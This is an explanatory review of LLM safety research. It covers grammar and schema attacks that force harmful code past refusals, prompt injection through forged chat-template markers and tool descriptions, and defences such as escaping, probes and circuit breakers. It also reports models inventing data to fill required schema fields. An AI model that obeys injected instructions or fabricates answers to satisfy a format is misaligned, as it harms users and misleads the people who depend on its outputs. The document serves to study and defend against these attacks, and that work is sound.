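The researchers used 502 requests from two benchmarks of malicious programming tasks. On five hosted models, including GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2.7, the grammar raised the average attack success rate from 22.0% to 67.4%. On five open-weight models, which complied far more often without it, the rate rose from 54.9% to 81.8%. The judge also assessed whether the code did what the request asked. By that stricter test, the average rose from 11.0% to 36.6% on the hosted models and from 36.6% to 54.6% on the open-weight ones. Many of the attacks counted as successful under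 the first test therefore produced code that had a harmful purpose but would not have worked as requested. On 100 sampled replies, the judge agreed with people 87% of the time on harmfulness and 85% on function.

The effect differed greatly between models. On one benchmark, the rate rose from 20.3% to 85.5% for MiniMax-M2.7 but only from 32.1% to 55.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5 often replied with a placeholder statement that does nothing, which works fairly well as a refusal when the output must be code. But a stricter grammar that excluded the placeholder raised GPT-5's rate to 70.3%.

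A classifier that checks the grammar would find nothing to flag here, but the harmful request appears openly in the user's message, so a message filter could catch it. Zhang, Lu and Li leave such filters out of their defences because they add delay and can't be enforced on a model that runs on someone else's machine. Their results on hosted models reflect whatever safeguards the providers were running at the time.

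### Required fields and missing data

Most people who use schemas aren't trying to get around a refusal, but they can run into a related problem when a schema has no place for "unknown". *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave thirteen models 40 social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. No honest answer could describe the reaction. The models answered in prose, in JSON where every field could say that the evidence was insufficient, or in JSON where the fields were required and had no such option. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models invented a reaction.

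| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 went from inventing an answer in 1 of 40 trials to inventing one in all 40, with the same post and question. Haiku invented none because it ignored the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials.

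Haiku could write its explanation in prose only because the prompt described the schema and no software enforced it. Constrained decoding would have made that impossible. GPT-5.5 could have written prose too, so its 100% result reflects how readily it follows a requested format and doesn't measure the effect of token masking.

Usman tested enforced schemas only on smaller open-weight models. Five of them invented an answer in 98% to 100% of trials when the schema had no "insufficient evidence" value, and in 100% when it had one. None of the five used that value in the main fields, which were sentiment, themes and sample reaction. Two of them used it 12 times in total in a less important field about controversy. Usman infers that the models recognized the option but avoided it where it would have replaced an answer. A simpler explanation is that these models usually invent answers with or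 without a schema, since they had already invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. Testing an enforced schema on GPT-5.5 would settle the effect of masking, but Usman did not do this.

A second set of inputs showed which kinds of field lead models to invent data. Usman gave the models 20 customer-support tickets for phone calls that had no transcripts. When the schema required a sentiment from a fixed list, GPT-5.5 invented one in all 20 cases, for example by calling the customer frustrated. It never invented a quotation, because a text field can hold a phrase such as "no quote available". When the schema required a list of complaints, it invented entries in 3 cases. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

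The Claude models invented nothing for these tickets. Haiku and Sonnet declined in prose. Opus returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a reason and a status of insufficient data. A program can read that JSON even though it doesn't match the schema.

Telling a model in the system prompt not to guess does not reliably stop it from inventing answers when the output has required fields. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut invented answers from 39% to 4% when models replied in prose. With required fields, it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though it cut Phi-4's rate from 100% to 0%. Each model had only ten trials in this test.

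### A schema with a place for rejection

An enforced schema does not necessarily make an agent less careful. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested agents that turn a customer's words into a restaurant order. The 300 cases included customers who named an allergy and then ordered a dish containing the allergen, and customers who asked for things not on the menu. Four open-weight models each handled every case twice, using the same prompt, which included the schema. The provider enforced the schema in only one of the two runs.

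Li counted an acceptance as unsafe if the agent approved an order that should not have gone to the kitchen. The table gives unsafe acceptances as a percentage of all cases.

| Model | Schema in the prompt only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.0 | 41.7 |
| Average | 18.4 | 16.1 |

Enforcement lowered the rate slightly, and for Llama and Gemma the drop is unlikely to be chance. This schema had a status field with three values, for accepting the order, asking for clarification and rejecting it for safety. A model that would have rejected an order in prose could therefore reject it in the required format. The result shows that constrained decoding need not make a model less cautious if the format lets it ask for clarification or refuse. Li did not test a schema without those options, so the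 result can't show that schemas are safe in general.

Enforcing the schema gave every reply the correct format but did not ensure that the orders were right. Even GPT-OSS produced the exact order in only 81.3% of cases with enforcement, compared with 83.0% without it. Qwen3-30B accepted an order for fries with cheese sauce from a customer who had ruled out dairy. Li advises using ordinary software to check each order against the menu and the safety rules before anything acts on it.

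### Screening schemas and limiting fixed text

Screening the schema as well as the message is the simplest defence against fixed harmful text, and the fall from 95.8% to 7.9% is a large effect for one extra classifier. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the classifier blocks harmless schemas, which a provider would need to know. A service that sorts reported posts might list "threat" and "fraud" among its permitted values, and a classifier that reacts to such words would block it. A variant of the attack also still succeeded on 75.8% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4o when a second model screened the prompt and schema together.

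A provider could instead limit how much fixed text a schema may contain. OpenAI already had such a limit, judging by an error message posted in the forum thread *Possible Structured Output Schema Length Error Bug in API*. It capped the total length of field names, definition names and permitted values at 15,000 characters. A request and an agreeable opening take up far less than that, so a cap of that size does little for safety. A much lower cap would hurt developers who need long lists of product codes or countries.

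Restricting only sentence-length fields that have a single permitted value would inconvenience honest developers much less. They already know what text such a field will contain, so their program can add it after the model responds. Short fixed labels, such as one that marks an object as an address, could still be allowed. But this limit wouldn't restrict an ordinary code grammar, which contains no sentences.

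### Adding a way to refuse

The remaining remedies are meant to keep a refusal available whatever format the caller sets. The simplest is to put a refusal option in every schema. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested this idea with 300 harmful requests, rewritten as multiple-choice questions whose four answers were all harmful. They asked the models to choose one and explain why. The prompt listed the options, but no grammar enforced them. In a second run, they added a fifth option, to refuse. The table gives attack success rates in percent on the English questions.

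| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |

The refusal option nearly solved the problem for five models but barely helped Llama, which chose it in only 2.0% of cases. In another 33.3%, Llama refused in its own words instead of choosing a listed option. A grammar that allowed only the five options would have blocked those refusals, so the share of cases in which Llama failed to refuse could have been higher than 64.7%.

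The river example shows why a model may leave a refusal option unused. Suppose the grammar also allows a code for "no data", and the model gives that code a probability of 0.03. The probabilities of the allowed tokens now add up to 0.08, so after masking the brace gets 0.5, the square bracket 0.125 and the code 0.375. Masking shares out the 0.90 that the model gave to "Sorry" among all allowed tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, instead of giving it all to the code that means the same thing. If the code had started at 0.001, it would end up with about 0.02. So a refusal option works well only if the model already tends to use it, either from training or because the prompt explains it. The safety note that Wu and colleagues added to function descriptions probably worked for this reason.

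The position of the option to refuse also matters. If a schema offers it only at the start of the reply, the model has to decide before the software has written any fixed text. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, that text contains the harmful request, so a model that had seen only the harmless message would have no reason to refuse yet. The schema would have to offer the option again after the fixed text, and by then the reply already has an agreeable opening.

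### Training a model to decline inside the format

If an output format leaves room for a refusal but a model doesn't use it, developers can train the model to do so. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones in the same layout. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to 0.0%, and the model refused none of 60 harmless ones. An earlier attempt that used only the harmful questions had taught the model to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. This was a small pilot on one model, which could still refuse in prose.

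Zhang, Lu and Li trained models for the harder case, in which software prevents them from writing any prose. They used direct preference optimisation, ranking refusals highest, then harmless code, then harmful code. The harmless code was random snippets unrelated to the request, five for each of 2,000 malicious prompts. For comparison, they trained the same models only to prefer refusals to harmful code. The table gives attack success rates in percent with the Python grammar enforced.

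| Model | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1 | 77.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3 | 45.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.7 | 46.6 | 7.9 |

The middle column is good evidence that refusal training carries over poorly to a format that doesn't allow refusals. Without the grammar, the same training brought Qwen2.5-Coder-7B down to 5.4%. The method with harmless code also held up when an attacker could revise the grammar up to ten times to exclude the model's harmless replies; the highest rate was 12.6%. Unlike GPT-5's placeholder, its random snippets follow no single pattern, so it is hard to write a grammar that excludes them without also excluding what a harmful program needs.

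On ordinary programming tasks, the trained Qwen models solved about as many problems as before, but Llama's average fell from 53.7% to 46.9%. The benchmarks don't cover legitimate requests that the model mistakes for malicious ones. A security engineer who made such a request would get working code that does something else, with no explanation, which is worse for a person than a refusal.

### A refusal token that no grammar can block

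Zhang and colleagues propose changing the decoding software so that certain tokens stay available under every grammar. The provider would add a refusal token to the allowed set A at each step. If the model picked that token, the software would stop and report a refusal instead of returning a document.

If training had taught the model to give the refusal token the 0.90 probability it now gives "Sorry", a refusal in the river example would be about as likely as it is without constraints. The allowed tokens' probabilities would add up to 0.95, so after rescaling the refusal token would get 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. Without that training, the refusal token would have the same weakness as the code for "no data".

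Developers would have to handle replies that do not match their schema, but they already do on the main hosted APIs, which report refusals separately. Attacks using fixed schema text succeeded against GPT-4o, which shows that a separate refusal channel is not enough if the model rarely uses it.

Zhang and colleagues only sketch the proposal and report no test of it. An implementation would need to account for a shortcut in decoding software, which saves time by appending text without running the model wherever only one token is valid, as in a schema's fixed text. The model could not choose the refusal token until the software had finished writing that text. A provider could run the model at those steps too, which would lose some of the time saved, or train it to use the token at the first opportunity afterwards, when its reply would already contain the harmful request and the agreeable opening.

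## Can an outsider control the format through data the agent reads?

An outsider can influence the format of an agent's output but cannot dictate it. In this case the caller is honest, and the hostile text reaches the agent through a web page, an email or some other tool result. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Some of its strongest forms imitate the chat template's markers, so that part of a web page looks to the model like a new message from the user.

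Suppose a stranger has added text to the weather page that the agent read to find the temperature in Paris. The text imitates the end of the tool result and then a user message asking about Oslo. If the model mistakes the imitation for a real message, its next tool call will look up Oslo.

An outsider can't fix the first tokens of a reply with prefill or block tokens with a schema, as a caller can. If x is the trusted part of the prompt and d is the outsider's text, the model chooses each token of the reply with probability p(y_t | x, d, y₁ … y_t₋₁), and d only changes these probabilities. The real template closes the tool result and opens the assistant's turn after d, so the model writes its whole reply and can always answer about Paris.

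On the other hand, the outsider often has no refusal to overcome, because looking up Oslo or forwarding an email is harmless if the user wants it. The only problem is that the request comes from someone else. Developers therefore train models to follow an order of authority, in which system instructions outrank the user's and tool results are treated as information, not commands. Imitation markers exploit that training by making the outsider's text appear to come from someone with more authority.

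### Forged messages in tool results

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) compared ordinary injected instructions with the same instructions wrapped in imitation markers. One of its benchmarks, AgentDojo, runs complete tasks in simulated workplaces. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step the outsider wanted. The table gives the AgentDojo results for six open-weight models, in percent.

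| Model | Attack success, plain text | Attack success, imitation markers | User's task done, plain text | User's task done, imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 50.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.3 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 15.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 78.4 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 71.5 | 35.0 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 41.7 | 29.8 |
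| Average | 5.18 | 32.05 | 46.4 | 32.6 |

A low success rate for plain injections did not predict a low rate for injections with markers, as GPT-OSS shows. The 32% average also understates the danger if an agent reads many hostile pages. In five independent attempts at the average rates, the chance of at least one success is 23% in plain text and 86% with markers. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that checks whether the agent calls the outsider's tool after one poisoned result, the average success rate rose from 15.13% in plain text to 45.90% with markers.

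Chang and colleagues also replaced the bare instruction with an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant agree on the extra task. The average success rate on AgentDojo was 20% in plain text and 39% with markers, so persuasion and markers each contributed. In another variant, they added text resembling the start of a tool call, which is the closest an outsider comes to forcing one. This raised the basic attack's success rate by 3 to 16 percentage points on four of the five models tested and lowered it by 4 on GPT-OSS.

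The attack also worked on some hosted models whose templates are secret. With markers from a related open-weight model, the success rate rose from 6.4% to 40.1% on GPT-4o and from 8.2% to 37.0% on Grok-3, but only from 8.2% to 10.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for effective layouts and reached an average success rate of 79.76% on AgentDojo, compared with 38.46% for ChatInject in the same tests. Tests of 942 commercial agents then found 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. That is a far lower rate than on the benchmark, although a single vulnerability can affect many agents.

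### The marker's text or its reserved token?

A real marker normally reaches the model as one special token. When the same characters appear in a tool result, the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) may produce that special token or split the characters into ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to identical text, so a log would not show the difference.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) used this to separate the effect of the token from that of the text in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They ran the same injections on four open-weight models, once with the markers as special tokens and once with the markers split. Because splitting a marker makes the prompt longer, they compared the split version with a control that kept the special tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere until the lengths matched. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 400 InjecAgent cases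 in which the outsider wants a harmful action.

| Model | Special tokens, length matched | Same text as ordinary tokens | No markers, roles named in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 |

On three of the models, most of the attack's success depended on the special tokens. On Qwen3-8B, it depended mainly on the text, and capitalising one letter in each split marker reduced the attack's success by 39 points.

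Deng and colleagues had concluded from the same Qwen model that the attack succeeds because of tag-like syntax and that special tokens hardly matter. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's intended tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%, but removing the brackets cut it to 0.05%.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the conflict to a ceiling effect. The earlier test used only cases in which the forged markers already worked and plain text failed, and the measured probability was so close to 100% that it had little room to fall. In their own Qwen data, this probability also barely moved, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 54 percentage points. On Llama, the probability itself fell by 40 percentage points. The ceiling effect explains both sets of results, so the evidence now favours the view that special tokens matter a great deal on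 most of these models, though syntax matters too, particularly on Qwen.

The special token's influence seems to come from the vector (list of numbers) that represents it at the model's input. On Llama, the attack still succeeded 96.1% of the time when another special token's vector was used at each marker position, but only 58.4% of the time with the average of the word pieces' vectors. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate special tokens with message boundaries during chat training, where these tokens appear only at real boundaries. In all three pairs of models they compared, the chat version responded more strongly to special tokens than its base model did.

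When the researchers suppressed Qwen's reasoning, the success rate of the attack with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the attack with special tokens became slightly more successful. Qwen apparently needed reasoning to conclude that the ordinary text was a new message. Special tokens also helped the attack in AgentDojo's longer tasks. On Qwen3-8B, they raised the success rate over ordinary tokens by 10.3 points, about the same as on InjecAgent. On Qwen3-32B, the increase was 6.8 points, compared with 18 on InjecAgent.

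### Newer models and imitation markers

Ordinary text alone can still fool newer hosted models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) use "role spoofing" for injections that impersonate the user. They gave models the malicious tasks from AgentDojo's office setting both as real user requests and as forged user messages inside tool results. The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks, in percent.

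| Model | Real user request | Forged message in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 |

The first column is the right baseline because it leaves out what a model would refuse to do for anyone. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate for real requests, but it obeyed forged ones at the same rate. In a second test with harmless office and household tasks, the forgery succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The researchers let the outsider's text reach the model unescaped, so products that clean tool results may do better.

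Edelman and colleagues used different models from Zhan and colleagues, and they combined the markers with text that read like a normal user request. These differences may explain why their rates seem to conflict with the drop that Zhan and colleagues measured. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, had already found that wording alone can mislead a model about who is speaking. They trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to recognise the role of a piece of text, using identical web text under different role markers so that the classifiers could not learn from style. When they put user-style text inside a tool result, the classifiers still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user.

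The measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the injected command least like user text and 70% when it rated the command most like it. An outsider can also imitate the assistant. Adding invented reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate of such attacks to between 56% and 70% on six OpenAI models, most of which had almost never followed the plain command. In a related chat experiment, rewording the forged reasoning to remove that style, without changing the argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

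Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides role markers. Edelman and colleagues got more mixed results when they asked models who had sent a snippet. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers around neutral text did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. A forged message with both the right style and the right markers works on both kinds of model.

### Structured data and tool descriptions

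An outsider can imitate a single field instead of a whole message. Many tools return records with labelled fields, some of which strangers can write. A hotel review, for instance, has the guest's text and a field where the booking site confirms that the guest stayed there. A parser reads the guest's text as one value, but a model may mistake part of it for the confirmation field. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this kind of confusion in 157 cases, some with data from GitHub and Google Workspace. Depending on the model, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON and in 33.3% to 100% with web page structure.

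Such text can also steer the arguments of a tool call. *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents*, a post by the security company Zenity Labs, describes agents that read a partly completed structure and fill in the rest, much as a model continues a prefilled reply. The outsider may get the agent to add fields to a legitimate call, put a dangerous value in an existing field, or follow an entire invented workflow. The company demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but published no success rates.

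Outsiders can also reach an agent through tool definitions. The caller normally writes these, but many agents load tools from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A stranger who publishes a tool then writes text that enters the system prompt. *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agent products, six of them for programming, with models from 2025.

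In six of the products, a malicious description could make the model write its tool calls in a format that the product's software rejected. The agent then stopped working until someone removed the description. This gives an outsider control over the output format, but only to break the agent. In five products, a description alone could lead the agent to run an outsider's command. When the tool's results repeated the instruction, the attack worked in six products, and it succeeded in nine of ten attempts on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4. The seventh product had no tool for running commands.

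### Keep special tokens out of untrusted text

Developers often start by adding a warning to the prompt, but Chang and colleagues found that their attack succeeded more often against three such defences than a plain injection did with no defence. Preventing forged special tokens is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The software can encode untrusted text separately, with a tokenizer that cannot produce special tokens. This needs no training and preserves every character. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports that a defence of this kind stopped forged messages in tests where an instruction to treat the text as data stopped only plain injections.

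The default settings are worth checking for anyone who runs an open-weight model. Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, turned marker text inside a tool result into special tokens. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option to prevent this, but it covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Of the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 left out the markers for tool calls or tool results from their configurations. Forged blocks built from those markers alone had a success rate 9 to 20 points higher when the markers were read as single tokens than when they were read as ordinary text.

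Even complete coverage leaves the text itself in place, which can matter a lot. On the newer hosted models, attackers who adapted to the defence came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the success rate they had without it.

### Escape at every boundary

Escaping replaces characters that have a structural meaning with harmless substitutes. Web developers use it to stop a visitor's comment from becoming part of a page's code, and some prompt-building software has inherited the same rules. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) studied Handlebars, a templating language that inserts values into fixed text and escapes them for HTML by default.

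HTML escaping rewrites angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or hash signs. It therefore disabled three of the six marker styles that Rashidi tested, partly disabled one and left two untouched. On GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of attacks with one angle-bracket style from 56% to 12%, but attacks with a colon-based style succeeded every time with or without it. The overall success rate fell only from 68% to 54%.

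The choice of model mattered more. GPT-4.1 mini followed the injected instruction in every trial, even when the instruction had no markers, so escaping could do little to help. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injected instruction. The prompts also put the developer's instructions and the hostile text in one user message, which makes them harder for the model to tell apart than in an agent with separate roles.

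Rashidi advises developers to keep the default and to escape for the chat format they use. They need to escape text wherever it passes from one format to another, since text that is safe in a web page may not be safe in a prompt. But escaping guarantees only how a parser reads the text. In the JSON attacks on neighbouring fields, a parser would have kept the outsider's text in its own field, but the models still misread it. Escaping also doesn't remove a sentence that sounds as if the user wrote it.

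### Train models to tell roles apart

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can recognise that the text came from a tool, which protects against any wording, or it can recognise a familiar attack. They argue that current models mostly rely on recognising familiar attacks. The drawback, they argue, is that a model that learns to treat requests to upload files as suspicious must also treat the user's own upload requests as suspicious.

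An experiment by Edelman and colleagues supports the concern about familiar attacks. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B misjudged every snippet in both the fake-marker and misleading-content tests. Training it on fake markers protected it against new fake markers but not against misleading content. Training it on misleading content raised its accuracy to at most 36.2% on a few kinds of fake marker and did not help against Qwen's own format. Developers would therefore need to train against both, and even that might not produce a general ability to track roles.

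The software that runs a model always has a record of which text came from a tool. Edelman and colleagues use this record in a detector. They train a classifier on the model's activations to show which role the model assigns to each token, and the detector raises an alarm if the model treats part of a tool result as the user's words. The detector separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly, with very few false alarms. But it needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted API don't have, and it cannot detect an injection that persuades the model without impersonating anyone.

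### Check tool arguments before execution

If an outsider misleads the model, the caller's software can still stop the resulting tool call. Zenity Labs recommends rejecting any field that is not in the schema, accepting only approved values, and rebuilding the call with trusted software instead of running the model's text directly. The software that checks a call must also interpret it the same way as the software that runs it. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) shows that this does not happen automatically, because JSON can be interpreted in several ways.

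The check must also be able to block the call. In the Claude Code attack, a second model correctly flagged the command as suspicious, but its warning was only advisory and the main model went ahead. Cline, another product Xie and colleagues tested, had a mode in which the model itself filled in the field stating whether a command needed the user's approval. An outsider who misleads such a model can also get it to waive the approval.

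Checking a call's format does not reveal whether the call serves the user or an outsider. "Oslo" is as valid a location as "Paris", and a schema that limits the unit to Celsius or Fahrenheit accepts both cities. To catch a switch from one city to the other, the software would have to compare the call with the user's original request, or ask the user before doing anything that is hard to undo.

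## Can a model be trained to refuse after its opening has been fixed?

A model can learn to refuse even after someone else has written the start of its reply, known as a prefill. How well this works depends on the length of the prefill and on whether the model can still stop. Training on examples of recovery nearly eliminated successful attacks with prefills of up to 40 tokens on one older chat model. A second model trained the same way refused only about half of harmful requests when the prefill was 500 tokens long. Other defences change the model's activations, check the reply as the model writes it, or set a safe opening before an attacker can set a harmful one.

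### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues build each training example from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They keep only the beginning of the harmful answer and train the model to continue with the refusal, a switch that almost never appears in ordinary training data. For the chatbot that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel, the reply in such an example might read "The murderer is I can't give away the ending."

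The training minimises a weighted sum of two average losses:

L = 0.2 × E[−log p(r | x, h₁ … h_k)] + 0.8 × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

The first term is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability after the harmful opening. It counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write the opening. The opening's length, k, is zero in half the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ and the model's own earlier answers y′, so that the model keeps answering them as before. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 harmful examples.

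On Llama-2-7B-Chat, prefills of 5 to 40 tokens succeeded about half the time before the training and between 2.8% and 4.5% of the time after it. The training also reduced the success rate of an attack that adds optimised text to the prompt, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests. The model's ordinary answers beat those of a reference model 49.5% of the time after the training, compared with 51.8% before.

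All of those prefills were shorter than the longest openings in the training data. *Any-Depth Alignment* later tested a Gemma-2-9B model trained by this method on 500-token prefills. It refused 47.0% to 61.3% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. The training therefore has some effect on prefills longer than those it covered, but an attacker can weaken that effect by writing a longer prefill. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the trained Gemma model refused 12.8% and the original 14.0%. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* also reports that the method increased false refusals on Llama-2.

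### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) change the activations that accompany harmful text so that the model can no longer continue it coherently. They do not train the model to write a refusal.

The method uses two sets of text. One contains harmful replies, with the requests removed so that the model's usual refusal behaviour doesn't interfere. The other contains harmless conversations and some ordinary refusals, which should stay as they are. If a is an activation in the original model and a′ is the activation for the same text in the trained model, the two losses are:

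L_break = max(0, cos(a, a′)) for harmful text

L_keep = ‖a − a′‖ for the other text

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation for a spoiler were (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) would bring L_break to zero, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Later layers would then receive an activation unrelated to the one they normally use to write the spoiler. Training starts with all the weight on breaking and gradually shifts some to keeping until the two are equal.

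The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so an interrupted reply can turn into nonsense. Zou and colleagues suggest that software could detect the change in the activations, stop the reply and show the user a proper message. In one of their examples, the activations changed while the model was reading a harmful prefill, before it generated anything.

On the HarmBench benchmark, circuit breakers cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3-8B and from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral-7B. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. False refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama, and the increase on Llama would be a noticeable drawback in a popular product.

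### Circuit breakers under a forced schema

Zhang and colleagues tested the Llama-3-8B version against their attack, which puts fixed harmful text in a schema. They also tried a published prompt attack, alone and combined with the schema. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | 82 | 6 |
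| Fixed text in the schema | 84 | 32 |
| Both together | 94 | 78 |

With so few requests, the 32% could be anywhere from about 21% to 46%, but the gap between 32% and 78% is too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt attack keeps the model's activations from taking the form that triggers circuit breakers, and that the schema then commits the model to a harmful answer. This is plausible, but they did not measure the activations in this test.

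The defence did not noticeably interfere with normal structured output. On harmless schemas at three of four difficulty levels, the two models produced valid output at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. At the hardest level, the model with circuit breakers did 6 points better, a difference of only three schemas out of 50.

### When the model cannot end its reply

The 32% success rate is about ten times what Zou and colleagues measured for prefill on the same model, although the requests and judges differed. One likely reason for the gap is that a grammar blocks the token that ends the reply until the document is complete, whereas after a prefilled opening the model can write anything or stop.

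Suppose a model has a 5% chance of ending its reply at each token. Without a grammar constraining its output, the chance that it writes at least another 100 tokens is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a grammar enforces a schema that requires at least 100 more tokens, the chance becomes 100%. Zhang and colleagues note that an attempt to stop can then show up only as a worse continuation.

The schema limits how much these defenses can degrade the continuation. In a free-text field, a model trained on recovery examples could write an apology and a model with circuit breakers could write nonsense, but a field that accepts only listed values allows neither.

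The blocked end token probably doesn't fully explain the 32%. Zhang and colleagues describe circuit breakers as training the model to end its reply, but Zou and colleagues trained only for activations at right angles to the original ones. They left steering the model towards the end token to future work. The circuit breakers may also react less strongly to harmful text inside JSON than to the replies in their training data.

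### Checking the reply from outside

*Any-Depth Alignment* has the serving software stop the reply, without changing the model's weights. It relies on the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, where safety training has taught the model to start a refusal.

In the simpler version, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation so far. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software ends the real reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues the real reply.

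The other version reads the activation a at the inserted marker and doesn't generate any text. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, computes

p(harmful) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

and the software stops the reply if it classifies the text as harmful. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to 600,000 points in harmful and harmless replies, sampled every 25 tokens.

The researchers tested harmful prefills of up to 2,500 tokens with requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. As the prefill grew, the refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model from 2025, fell to between about 0% and 15%. Re-inserting the marker restored it to 90% or more at every length tested. The probe kept refusal near 100% on the open-weight models, which included gpt-oss-120b, but the researchers could not use it on Claude because the API doesn't reveal activations.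 Re-inserting the marker without the probe depends more on the model's own safety training. With this method, Gemma-2-9B refused 79.2% to 93.6% of requests after 500-token prefills, depending on the benchmark.

The depth test may overstate how well the probe works. The probe's harmful training examples and the test prefills both came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. Prompt attacks are a better check because the target model writes the harmful text itself. The table shows average success rates in percent for four prompt attacks on AdvBench, with the software checking every 25 tokens.

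| Model | No defence | Recovery training | Re-inserted marker | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5 | 62.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 | not tested | 7.5 | 2.0 |
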